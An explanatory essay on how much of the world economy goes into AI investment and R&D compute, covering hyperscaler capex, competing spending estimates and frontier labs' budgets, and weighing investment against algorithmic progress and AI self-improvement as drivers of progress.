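# Investment in AI as a Share of the World Economy, and How Far It Drives AI Progress

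## What does it mean to say that investment drives AI progress?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) takes an enormous amount of calculation, which costs money. To make a model like the one behind ChatGPT, a company repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes the work in deliberately simplified terms as building a large computer, using it to train a model on a very large body of data, then applying further techniques to draw out the abilities the model has picked up. Those computers have grown partly because chips have improved and partly because companies have bought far more chips. The companies' spending has grown many times faster than the world economy, so AI takes up a rising share of what the world produces.

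The investment thesis is that the rising share of the world economy invested in AI explains most of the pace of AI progress so far, and that AI systems improving themselves explain little of it. This share can't rise forever, so progress should slow when it stops rising, unless something else is driving progress by then.

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a version of the argument in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that, of the changes behind recent AI, spending on training hardware was the one that was "really off-trend", and he called the redirection of resources into AI "a one-time thing". His point about spending was about what had driven progress up to then. He also thought AI could come to speed up its own development, and most of the interview is about how that might happen.

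### The money

Gross world product (GWP), or world GDP, is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put it at $117 trillion for 2023 in a forecasting model it published that year.

AI investment means spending on the chips, data centres, networks and power that AI runs on, whatever people use them for. The investment share is this spending divided by gross world product (GWP). Companies record much of the spending as capital expenditure (capex), which covers lasting assets such as buildings and servers. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

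AI research and development (R&D) spending covers only the researchers, experiments and training runs that go into making better AI. A data centre used only to answer customers' questions adds to AI investment but not to R&D spending. The two can also grow at different speeds. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic, both frontier labs (companies that train models at or near the best current capability), were expanding their compute use faster than the industry as a whole. So the investment share is an imperfect guide to the resources behind the best models, and it could level off while the labs' budgets kept growing.

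### The compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used or available, measured in arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. AI companies use it in three ways. They use training compute to produce the model they release. They use experiment compute for the research that leads to the model, mostly trial runs that test whether an idea works. They use inference compute to run the model each time somebody uses it.

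Training is a fixed cost, because a company can copy a trained model without repeating the training, whereas every use of the model requires more inference compute. Training and inference compute can partly substitute for each other, because a model that spends longer on a problem often does better. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI and the economy affect each other, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes ten to a hundred times as much inference compute. This works only within limits, since extra running time won't help if a task is much too hard for the trained model.

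Price-performance is how much compute a dollar buys. *GATE* uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark, which costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. That is roughly 10^18 operations a year for each dollar spent on the chip alone. A large training run needs thousands of chips, plus cooling, power and fast connections, so real projects get less compute per dollar. How much compute a dollar buys also depends on how long the owner keeps the chip. In Epoch AI's 2023 model, owners replace a chip after three years if chips improve by 30 per cent a year, but after twelve if chips stop improving, since nothing better would be on sale.

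Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a company reach the same capability with less compute, no matter who finds the improvement. Suppose last year's methods needed 300 units of compute to reach a given test score and this year's need 100. Researchers express this gain as effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In this example, 100 units used with this year's methods count as 300 units used with last year's.

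The concept is useful, but it simplifies a lot. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress probably came from better training data. It also points out that some improvements save a larger fraction of compute in big training runs than in small ones, so no single efficiency figure is right at every scale.

### The growth identity

These quantities fit together in a short chain of multiplication. The investment share times GWP gives the dollars spent on AI. Dollars times compute per dollar gives compute. Compute times algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. In full:

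effective compute = investment share × GWP × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

This is true by definition. Epoch AI's 2023 model multiplies nearly the same factors, but uses the cost of the largest training run instead of total AI investment. It estimates the year in which the product will pass the amount that human-level AI might need.

When quantities multiply, their logarithms add, so we can count their growth in doublings. If spending doubles and algorithmic efficiency doubles twice, effective compute doubles three times, an eightfold rise. The growth of effective compute, in doublings per year, is therefore the sum of the growth of its four factors, and we can ask what share each one contributed.

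In a hypothetical year, the world economy produces $100 trillion and grows by 5 per cent. AI spending starts at $1 trillion and doubles. Compute per dollar rises by 40 per cent, and algorithms become three times as efficient.

| Factor | Start | One year later | Multiplied by | Doublings | Part of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment share | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 | 0.93 | 30% |
| GWP | $100 trillion | $105 trillion | 1.05 | 0.07 | 2% |
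| Compute per dollar | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 52% |
| Effective compute | 1 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 3.07 | 100% |

Almost all the growth in *spending* between the first two rows came from a rising share. Spending doubled, and the rising share accounted for 0.93 of that doubling. Had the share stayed at 1 per cent, spending would have risen from $1 trillion to only $1.05 trillion.

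In this example, the rising share of the world economy invested in AI supplied less than a third of the growth in *effective compute*, and algorithms supplied more than half. Anyone defending the investment thesis on numbers like these has to show either that algorithmic progress is slower than it looks or that the spending caused much of that progress.

The estimates Shulman used in 2023 support the thesis more strongly. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that training budgets were doubling about every six months, hardware efficiency about every two years, and algorithmic efficiency, judged mainly on image recognition, in somewhat under a year. That makes two doublings a year from budgets, half a doubling from hardware and a bit more than one from algorithms. Budgets are therefore the largest single contribution, at roughly half of the total.

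The four factors affect one another, which complicates all such calculations. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms, as Shulman noted in the same interview. Better algorithms make AI more useful, which attracts more spending. Very large chip orders strain the factories, so *GATE* models the worldwide cost of each unit of compute as rising with purchases. The factors also differ in timing, because a better algorithm can run on every chip already installed, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. The identity divides up past growth, but saying that investment "drives" progress is a claim about what would have happened to algorithms if investment had stayed flat, which the identity can't show.

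### Why the share matters

A dollar spent on AI buys the same chips whether it comes from growth in the economy or from growth in AI's share of it, but the two kinds of growth differ in how long they can last.

GWP grows slowly. The International Monetary Fund's October forecast, reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), puts world economic growth at 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, after 3.5 per cent in 2025. At 3.1 per cent a year, GWP takes about 23 years to double. If AI spending grew only that fast, it would take just as long to double, compared with one year in the example above.

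The share can rise much faster, but only for a while. If spending kept doubling every year while the economy grew by 5 per cent, as in the invented example, AI spending would equal the world's entire output in a little over seven years. The practical ceiling is well below 100 per cent, because people also need food, housing and other goods and services.

Forecasters have to build such a ceiling into their models or they get nonsense. In 2023, Epoch AI limited the share of GWP that a single training run could take, with a tentative range of 0.0137 to 1.46 per cent. That was $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at that year's GWP, so Epoch was very unsure where the limit lay. Under such a ceiling, spending rises quickly while it is far below the limit, slows as it gets close, and eventually grows only as fast as the economy.

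Shifts in other ratios also produce growth that eventually runs out. A lab can train a bigger model without more AI investment if it moves chips from inference to training, or if it puts more of its research compute into one large run. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson attributes much of the recent progress to a rise in the fraction of all computer chips that companies use to train AI, and adds that this rise "can only go on for so long".

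If the share in the example stayed constant after the first year while chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, effective compute would still grow 4.4-fold in the second year, instead of 8.4-fold. Growth would slow more if algorithmic progress itself depended on fast-growing budgets.

### Three drivers that people confuse

Debates about AI progress often run together three different things that might be behind it.

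AI progress can come from three sources. The first is more spending, as when a lab keeps its methods, buys ten times as many chips and trains a more capable model. The second is better algorithms that people find, such as the transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models have used since researchers invented it. The third is self-improvement, which here means that AI systems find better algorithms and the improved systems then speed up the next round of research.

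AI self-improvement comes in degrees. An AI that helps human researchers write code faster already contributes to it, long before any system could design its successor alone. Davidson guessed that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast once AI could do a fifth of its intellectual tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast at two-fifths.

Even if AI did almost nothing to advance AI research before 2025, human ingenuity, rather than investment, could explain the progress of those years. People who doubt self-improvement sometimes overlook this and argue as if spending were the only alternative. The two explanations also overlap, since companies pay for the researchers and for the experiments that show which ideas work. To settle the question, we would need to know how fast people would have improved algorithms on a flat budget, and nobody has run that experiment.

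A dispute from November 2026 shows how hard it is to attribute AI progress to particular causes, even with good access to a lab. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. Outsiders can check only some of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

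Even if training compute is ruled out as a cause of the acceleration, experiment compute may still explain some of it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines this possibility with a formula in which the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to research labour, human or AI, raised to the power 0.55, times research compute raised to the power 0.45. Under that formula, doubling labour alone speeds progress up by 46 per cent, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Once Tadepalli allowed for this, AI's share of the acceleration fell from METR's 80 per cent to under half.

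Even then, how much credit investment gets depends partly on how causes are counted. Money paid for the extra chips, but according to Tadepalli, the company had reason to buy them because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test.

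## What share of the world economy goes into AI?

An estimated 0.8 per cent of world output in 2026 is going into AI investment. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, as Federal Reserve economists point out in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The accounts record a new data centre partly as construction and partly as computers, in the same category as office laptops. Researchers therefore start from company accounts or broad official categories and make assumptions about how much of the money is for AI.

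### Goldman Sachs' estimate

The broadest careful estimate is in Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (August 2026), which puts worldwide AI investment at about $1 trillion for the year, with $581 billion of it in the US.

Its economists began with the capex of the US hyperscalers, which analysts forecast at $794 billion for 2026. They subtracted what those companies had spent in 2022, reasoning that nearly all the increase since then has gone into AI. They then added spending by listed US firms with a stake in AI, similar firms abroad, and important private companies, whose spending they took from press reports. They counted all of the private companies' capex as AI investment, but only the increase over 2022 for foreign firms and those with a weaker link to AI.

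They then estimated the same total in two other ways. The first used profits. If companies buy more AI equipment than expected in 2022, the sellers should earn more than expected, so the economists measured how far profits and profit forecasts had risen above the 2022 projections. The second started from US government investment data. The economists measured how US imports relate to US AI investment, then used trade data to infer investment in other countries.

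Both checks gave about $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the US for 2026. The methods agree less well about earlier years, so those figures are less certain. Their average estimate of total investment since 2022 is $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, which means more than half of it was invested in 2026 alone.

Goldman puts its total at 0.9 per cent of world GDP, which looks slightly high. The unrounded total is $1.019 trillion, according to Serrari Group's *Goldman Sachs Sees Global AI Spending Topping $1 Trillion*. The IMF's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world output as $126.3 trillion for 2026, and the IMF's October forecast is above $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Goldman's total is 0.8 per cent of either figure. It would round to 0.9 per cent only if world GDP were no more than $120 trillion, so the bank presumably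 used an older or narrower measure of GDP.

These figures convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The IMF also publishes figures at purchasing power parity, which adjust for the lower cost of things like rent and haircuts in poorer countries. On that basis, the world economy is $222.8 trillion and the AI share is less than 0.5 per cent. Market rates are better for measuring AI's share because chips trade internationally and aren't much cheaper in poorer countries.

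### The share since 2015

A longer series has to use hyperscaler capex, which is the largest part of the total and the easiest to trace back. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* covers 2020 onwards, with analysts' consensus for the latest year. For 2015, Voronoi puts the combined capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at $23.8 billion. The table divides these amounts by the IMF's April figures for GWP. The 2015 row is approximate because it uses average GWP for 2007 to 2016, from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025). The last two columns subtract the 2022 level, as Goldman does, but only for the hyperscalers.

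| Year | GWP ($ trillion) | Hyperscaler capex ($ billion) | Share of GWP | Capex above 2022 level ($ billion) | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 71 | 24 | 0.03% | – | – |
| 2020 | 86.2 | 97 | 0.11% | – | – |
| 2021 | 98.4 | 131 | 0.13% | – | – |
| 2022 | 102.7 | 159 | 0.15% | 0 | 0% |
| 2023 | 107.2 | 154 | 0.14% | below 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 111.6 | 241 | 0.22% | 82 | 0.07% |
| 2025 | 118.2 | 416 | 0.35% | 257 | 0.22% |
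| 2026 | 126.3 | 777 | 0.62% | 618 | 0.49% |

Total hyperscaler capex has risen from about 0.03 per cent to about 0.6 per cent of the world economy in eleven years. But much of the early rise had little to do with AI. Capex roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2020, mainly because businesses were moving their computing to the cloud.

The column for capex above the 2022 level understates AI spending. It shows zero for 2022 and 2023, when companies were certainly buying chips for AI. Economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada put US spending on AI compute at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, according to a summary of their paper in the newsletter Import AI. That is 0.03, 0.08 and 0.19 per cent of GWP. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are close to those in the table, although the paper covers only the US and the table covers a few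 companies' spending worldwide.

The choice of baseline affects the 2024 estimate far more than the 2026 one. If half of the hyperscalers' 2022 capex was already for AI, the estimate for every later year would rise by $80 billion. That would nearly double the 2024 figure but add only 0.06 percentage points to the 2026 share. If capex for other purposes grew in line with the world economy after 2022 instead of staying constant, the 2026 figure would fall by about $37 billion, or 0.03 percentage points.

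Spending by companies other than the hyperscalers is a bigger uncertainty. Goldman's total is about $400 billion more than the hyperscalers' $618 billion in the table, and the data behind the difference are weaker. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock-market analysis, lists planned capex of $85.6 billion at SpaceX, which builds AI data centres as well as rockets, and $38 billion at CoreWeave and $27 billion at Nebius, which both rent out computing for AI. These total about $150 billion, though not all of SpaceX's spending is for AI. The rest of the $400 billion must come from many other companies, including Asian ones.

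Much less data is available for the years before 2015. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms’ Capital-Spending Index Nears 6,800 From Its 2011 Base* (2026) tracks five companies' capital spending from an index of 100 at the end of 2011 to almost 6,800 in mid-2026, but the index uses cumulative figures, so we can't work out a single year's spending from it.

The other early numbers measure fundraising and deals, so they don't belong in the table. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite an earlier survey in which private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and public offerings, mergers and acquisitions in AI rose from $5 billion to $23 billion. A start-up may not spend the money it raises until years later, and may spend it on salaries or advertising. Acquisitions transfer money between owners without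 building anything. The figures also leave out what Google and other large companies spent on AI internally. When a start-up rents cloud servers, its funding pays for machines already counted in a hyperscaler's capex.

The early figures show how fast investors' interest was growing, with the two categories together rising about fivefold in six years, or 32 per cent a year. Hyperscaler capex grew at about the same rate between 2015 and 2020. So money was moving into AI quickly well before ChatGPT, but from a small base and much more slowly than it has since 2023.

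### Why other totals differ

Published figures for AI investment in 2026 range from under $800 billion to $2.75 trillion, mostly because writers define it differently. The percentages vary even more because some writers divide by US GDP and others by world GDP.

Even for the same few companies, capex figures vary by source. For Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2025, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion, while Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives $416 billion. With Oracle, the total is $448 billion according to Voronoi. Much of the gap between $359 billion and $416 billion probably comes from finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like buying equipment on credit. Platformonomics counts them, but only some of the companies include them in the capex they announce. To treat the companies consistently, Epoch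 AI uses their regulatory filings to add up cash spending on property and equipment and new finance leases.

Adding up companies' investment can count leased servers twice. When one company buys servers and leases them to another, the owner records a purchase and the user may also record a new finance lease. Goldman excludes finance leases where it can, but some companies don't report them separately, so some double counting may remain.

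Capex figures can also miss investment in buildings that a company leases. Meta has a 20 per cent stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings once they open, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Meta's partners are putting up the other $33 billion or so, which Meta's capex doesn't include even though the buildings are for Meta.

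Capex also pays for things other than AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion went to Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. Much of the rest went to satellites and to warehouses and trucks for its retail business. The cloud business also serves many customers who don't use AI. Goldman's 2022 baseline is a rough way to remove this other spending, but it leaves in any growth in Amazon's warehouse budget since then.

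The analysts' forecast of $794 billion in hyperscaler capex equals 2.4 per cent of US GDP, but the hyperscalers build in many countries. Goldman estimates that AI investment within the US, including by other companies, is 1.8 per cent of GDP. The capex forecast therefore overstates US investment by about $200 billion and understates world investment by about the same amount.

*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), written for Epoch AI, gives a much lower US figure, putting AI investment at about 0.8 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5 per cent, up from an average of 0.7 per cent in 2015 to 2022.

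That estimate uses official statistics where possible. Juniewicz extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP and attributed all spending above the trend to AI. She then added data-centre construction and her own estimate of spending on network equipment, based on suppliers' sales and market shares. The computer spending tracks imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, which supports the method. But the method will miss some AI spending if businesses cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI.

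Part of the gap between 0.8 and 1.8 per cent is due to timing. Spending rose quickly during 2026, so the first quarter was the lowest of the year. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest companies spent about $133 billion in that quarter, while their full-year plans imply an average of about $182 billion a quarter. If US investment as a whole followed the same path, 0.8 per cent in the first quarter would mean about 1.1 per cent for the year, which would account for roughly a third of the gap. Goldman also counts more kinds of spending, and the official data may be too low. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that US statistics probably miss some of the investment by the five largest builders.

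None of these percentages measures how much AI adds to economic growth. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports, and most of the computing equipment going into American data centres comes from abroad. The Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent that quarter. For the world as a whole, imports don't reduce the total, because one country's imports are another's exports. The IMF raised its growth forecasts for suppliers of AI hardware, including South Korea and Malaysia, as reported in The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

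In November, Goldman forecast that AI spending will reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, equal to nearly 4 per cent of the US economy, according to CNA (2026). In August, the bank had expected 2.5 per cent for 2027. Part of the gap arises because the November figure is an annualised rate, which is what companies would spend in a year if they kept up their current pace. When spending is growing fast, the annualised rate at the end of a year is well above the total for that year. Goldman also expected spending to pass $900 billion by the end of 2026. If it rises steadily from there to $1.4 trillion, the total for 2027 would be about $1.15 trillion, or a little over 3 per cent of US GDP. The rest of the gap probably comes from a wider definition, since the November forecast includes intellectual property such as software, and perhaps from a more optimistic outlook. Spending of $1.4 trillion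 would be about 1.1 per cent of the world economy.

The largest total comes from the research firm Gartner, which puts worldwide AI spending at $2.75 trillion in 2026, or 2.2 per cent of GWP. That total includes $576 billion for services such as consulting and $458 billion for software, according to Business Standard, and neither is AI investment as defined here. A total like this can also count the same money more than once. If a bank pays a software company for an AI product, the software company pays a cloud provider to run it, and the cloud provider buys servers, all three payments can be counted as AI spending even though the servers are built only once.

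Gartner's figure for infrastructure alone is $1.56 trillion, still one and a half times Goldman's total. Servers designed for AI make up only a third of it, so the category must include much more than the machines in AI data centres. Gartner's figures are useful for measuring customers' total spending on AI products, but they overstate the share of world output that goes into building the capacity to run AI.

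### How fast the share is rising

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that the five hyperscalers' capex has grown by about 70 per cent a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. We can use the growth identity from the previous section to split this growth into the rise in capex's share of the world economy and the growth of the economy itself.

GWP rose from $107.2 trillion in 2023 to $126.3 trillion in 2026, or about 5.6 per cent a year. Hyperscaler capex grew by about 70 per cent a year, so its share of GWP grew by about 61 per cent a year (1.70 / 1.056 = 1.61). Measured in doublings, about nine-tenths of the growth in spending came from the rising share (0.69 of 0.77 doublings a year) and one-tenth from the larger economy. Only about half of that tenth was real economic growth, as world output grew by 2.8 per cent a year after inflation. The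 other half came from higher prices and changes in exchange rates.

Epoch's starting point makes capex growth look a little faster, because capex dipped in 2023. Based on the figures in the table, capex grew 49 per cent a year from 2022 and 37 per cent a year from 2015. The split hardly changes with the starting year, and even since 2015, the rising share of the world economy going into capex accounted for more than four-fifths of the growth in capex.

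AI investment has grown faster than hyperscalers' total capex, because they already had large budgets for other things. US spending on AI compute rose about 2.4-fold in each of 2024 and 2025, according to estimates in Import AI. At that pace, economic growth explains only about a twentieth of the increase. AI investment can't keep outgrowing capex, because once AI takes up nearly all of it, the two can only grow at the same rate.

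### What companies and forecasters expect next

By late October 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion during the year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Fitzgerald puts the total at $720–740 billion. In January, the four companies' plans totaled about $640 billion. The October total is slightly lower than July's because Microsoft cut $5 billion from its plan after suppliers delivered capacity late.

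The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a lower figure for the quarter, $207 billion, but forecasts close to $750 billion for the year. Oracle plans to spend another $92.5 billion, although its financial year runs to May 2027. That would bring the five companies' total to about $820 billion, more than the $770 billion that Epoch got by extending its 70 per cent trend.

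The companies look set to spend more again in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Alphabet also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion between them. Epoch AI's trend for its five companies also leads to over $1 trillion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and the analysts in Vanguard's series expect about $1.1 trillion, or 0.8 per cent of GWP, from the hyperscalers alone. Gartner expects its much broader total to rise by 47.5 per cent to $4.05 trillion. Part of the increase will come from higher prices, especially for memory chips, so the amount of compute bought will rise by a smaller percentage than spending.

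In August, Goldman forecast that AI investment would rise from 0.9 per cent of world GDP in 2026 to 1.3 per cent in 2027 and 1.4 per cent in 2028. The share would grow by more than two-fifths in 2027 and by less than a tenth in 2028, both slower than the hyperscalers' growth of 61 per cent a year since 2023.

There is good reason to doubt that slowdown, because forecasts of AI spending have so far been too low. In 2023, Goldman Sachs thought AI investment could approach $200 billion worldwide by 2025. In 2025, the hyperscalers alone spent $257 billion more than they had in 2022. In October 2025, the bank put AI capex at less than 1 per cent of US GDP (investingLive, 2025), and ten months later it expected 1.8 per cent for 2026. Goldman's strategists think the analysts' capex forecasts for 2027 are probably too low as well.

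## How much of the money goes into research and development?

Perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the roughly $1 trillion going into AI in 2026 pays for R&D to make AI better. That is about 0.1 per cent of GWP. The rest pays for chips used to answer customers' questions or select the posts people see on social media, and for data centres that will open later.

No frontier lab publishes a figure for R&D spending that fits this definition, so researchers estimate it from leaked investor documents, testimony, and the prospectuses that companies must publish before they sell shares to the public. These sources mostly record rent, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies. When Microsoft buys a chip and rents it to OpenAI, the full price appears immediately in Microsoft's capex, while OpenAI pays for the chip over several years, along with the electricity and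 Microsoft's profit. Any ratio of R&D spending to AI investment in the same year is therefore approximate, because R&D spending is not simply a part of that investment.

### The labs' budgets

OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of this went to R&D and $1.8 billion to inference. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years and doubled the $1 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, its R&D compute came to $6 billion. The inference figure leaves out whatever Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

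Customers used a much larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split between R&D and inference at roughly equal. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill at $16 billion, which would mean about $8 billion for R&D. On these figures, the company's total compute spending more than doubled in 2025, while its spending on R&D compute grew by about 60 per cent.

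Epoch AI based its breakdown of Anthropic's costs on press reports of the company's projections for 2025. These implied $9.7 billion of total costs, including $4.1 billion for training, which Epoch treated as R&D compute. Inference came to $2.7 billion, and the remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and everything else. Epoch broke down costs the same way for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese AI companies that went public in January 2026.

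| Company and period | R&D compute ($ million) | Inference compute | Staff and other | Total | R&D compute's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 9,700 | 42% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 134 | 314 | 45% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 120 | 312 | 59% |

Anthropic has since published its accounts in the prospectus for its share sale, and Epoch's compute estimate was close. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, compared with $6.8 billion in Epoch's breakdown. Epoch's total was about $3 billion too low. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which means costs of about $12.7 billion. Most of the difference must be staff and other costs, perhaps because the projections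 left out share-based pay. If the $4.1 billion estimate for training is right, training was about a third of Anthropic's costs rather than 42 per cent.

Anthropic's compute spending shifted towards research in 2026. Its compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.95 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, went to training, research and internal use, compared with at least $1.2 billion, or just over half, in the first half of 2025. Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost, so Tom's Hardware took the total and subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free users could have cost. The remainder includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, its AI model, which counts as R&D when Claude writes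 code for a research project but not when it does ordinary office work.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute budgets are growing much faster than hyperscaler capex, which is growing 70 per cent a year. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which fits that trend.

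Some of this growth came from higher prices, so Anthropic's compute grew by less than its spending. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion, half its compute bill, on capacity rented at short notice. This capacity cost significantly more than the same compute would have under a long contract, according to the company's amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

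The contracts Anthropic has signed so far don't guarantee fourfold annual growth either. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, and expects to incur half of that before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That averages a little over $100 billion a year, compared with a current rate of $40 billion. At fourfold annual growth, Anthropic would pass that average in about nine months, so it would have to commit to much more to stay on trend.

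### Experiments and final training runs

The cost of training a model usually means the cost of the final training run, which produces the released version. This is a small part of what the company spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went on trial runs of various sizes, generating artificial training data, unreleased models and other research.

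MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public, but not the cost of each final training run. Denain and Wu estimated that cost from the number of operations needed to train each released model. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, averaging a quarter of that, would need about 3.3 million hours. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $6.7 million. The researchers didn't know what share of their top speed the chips had averaged or what the companies had paid for them, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values, including rents of mostly $1.50 to $3 an hour. They then compared the cost of the runs with R&D spending from a period ending one quarter earlier, since companies pay for research some months before they release the model.

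Estimating the cost of OpenAI's final training runs required more guesswork. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model in the sample, Epoch used the size of the data centre that probably trained it to estimate that the run took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and lasted 90 to 165 days. Values near the middle of those ranges (65,000 chips for 120 days), at $2 per chip-hour, give about $375 million. The total for all of OpenAI's final runs was roughly $500 million, so the result for OpenAI depends heavily on this one model.

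MiniMax's higher figure also depends on a single model, its video generator Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, final runs fall to 12.2 per cent of R&D compute spending, but this is too low because Denain and Wu couldn't also remove the cost of the experiments behind those models. For all three companies, the percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often as jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them.

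Even with these doubts, final training runs clearly made up the smaller part of spending on R&D compute, including at two companies that spent less than a twentieth as much on it as OpenAI. Developing a model therefore costs several times as much as its final run, perhaps as much as ten times. A competitor that can learn which ideas worked may skip many of the failed experiments and build a similar model for much less. If so, companies behind the frontier would be expected to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

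A lab that uses a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs could make those runs five times as large by raising the share to half, but it would then have far less compute for testing ideas.

### Chips and salaries

AI research is unusual in how much more it spends on equipment than on people. MiniMax spent three times as much on R&D compute as on its whole staff, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. Those staff costs include salespeople and managers, so the ratio of compute to researchers' pay was even higher. Based on the revenue and adjusted loss in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $21 billion. Its plan to spend $50 billion on compute over the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter, about three-fifths of those costs.

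Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than its headcount. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170 per cent in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its quarterly compute spending rose by 382 per cent over the same year, so annual compute spending per employee grew about 1.8-fold, to roughly $7.5 million. If two-thirds of that is still for research and internal use, that share is about $5 million per employee.

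### The labs' slice of the world's chips

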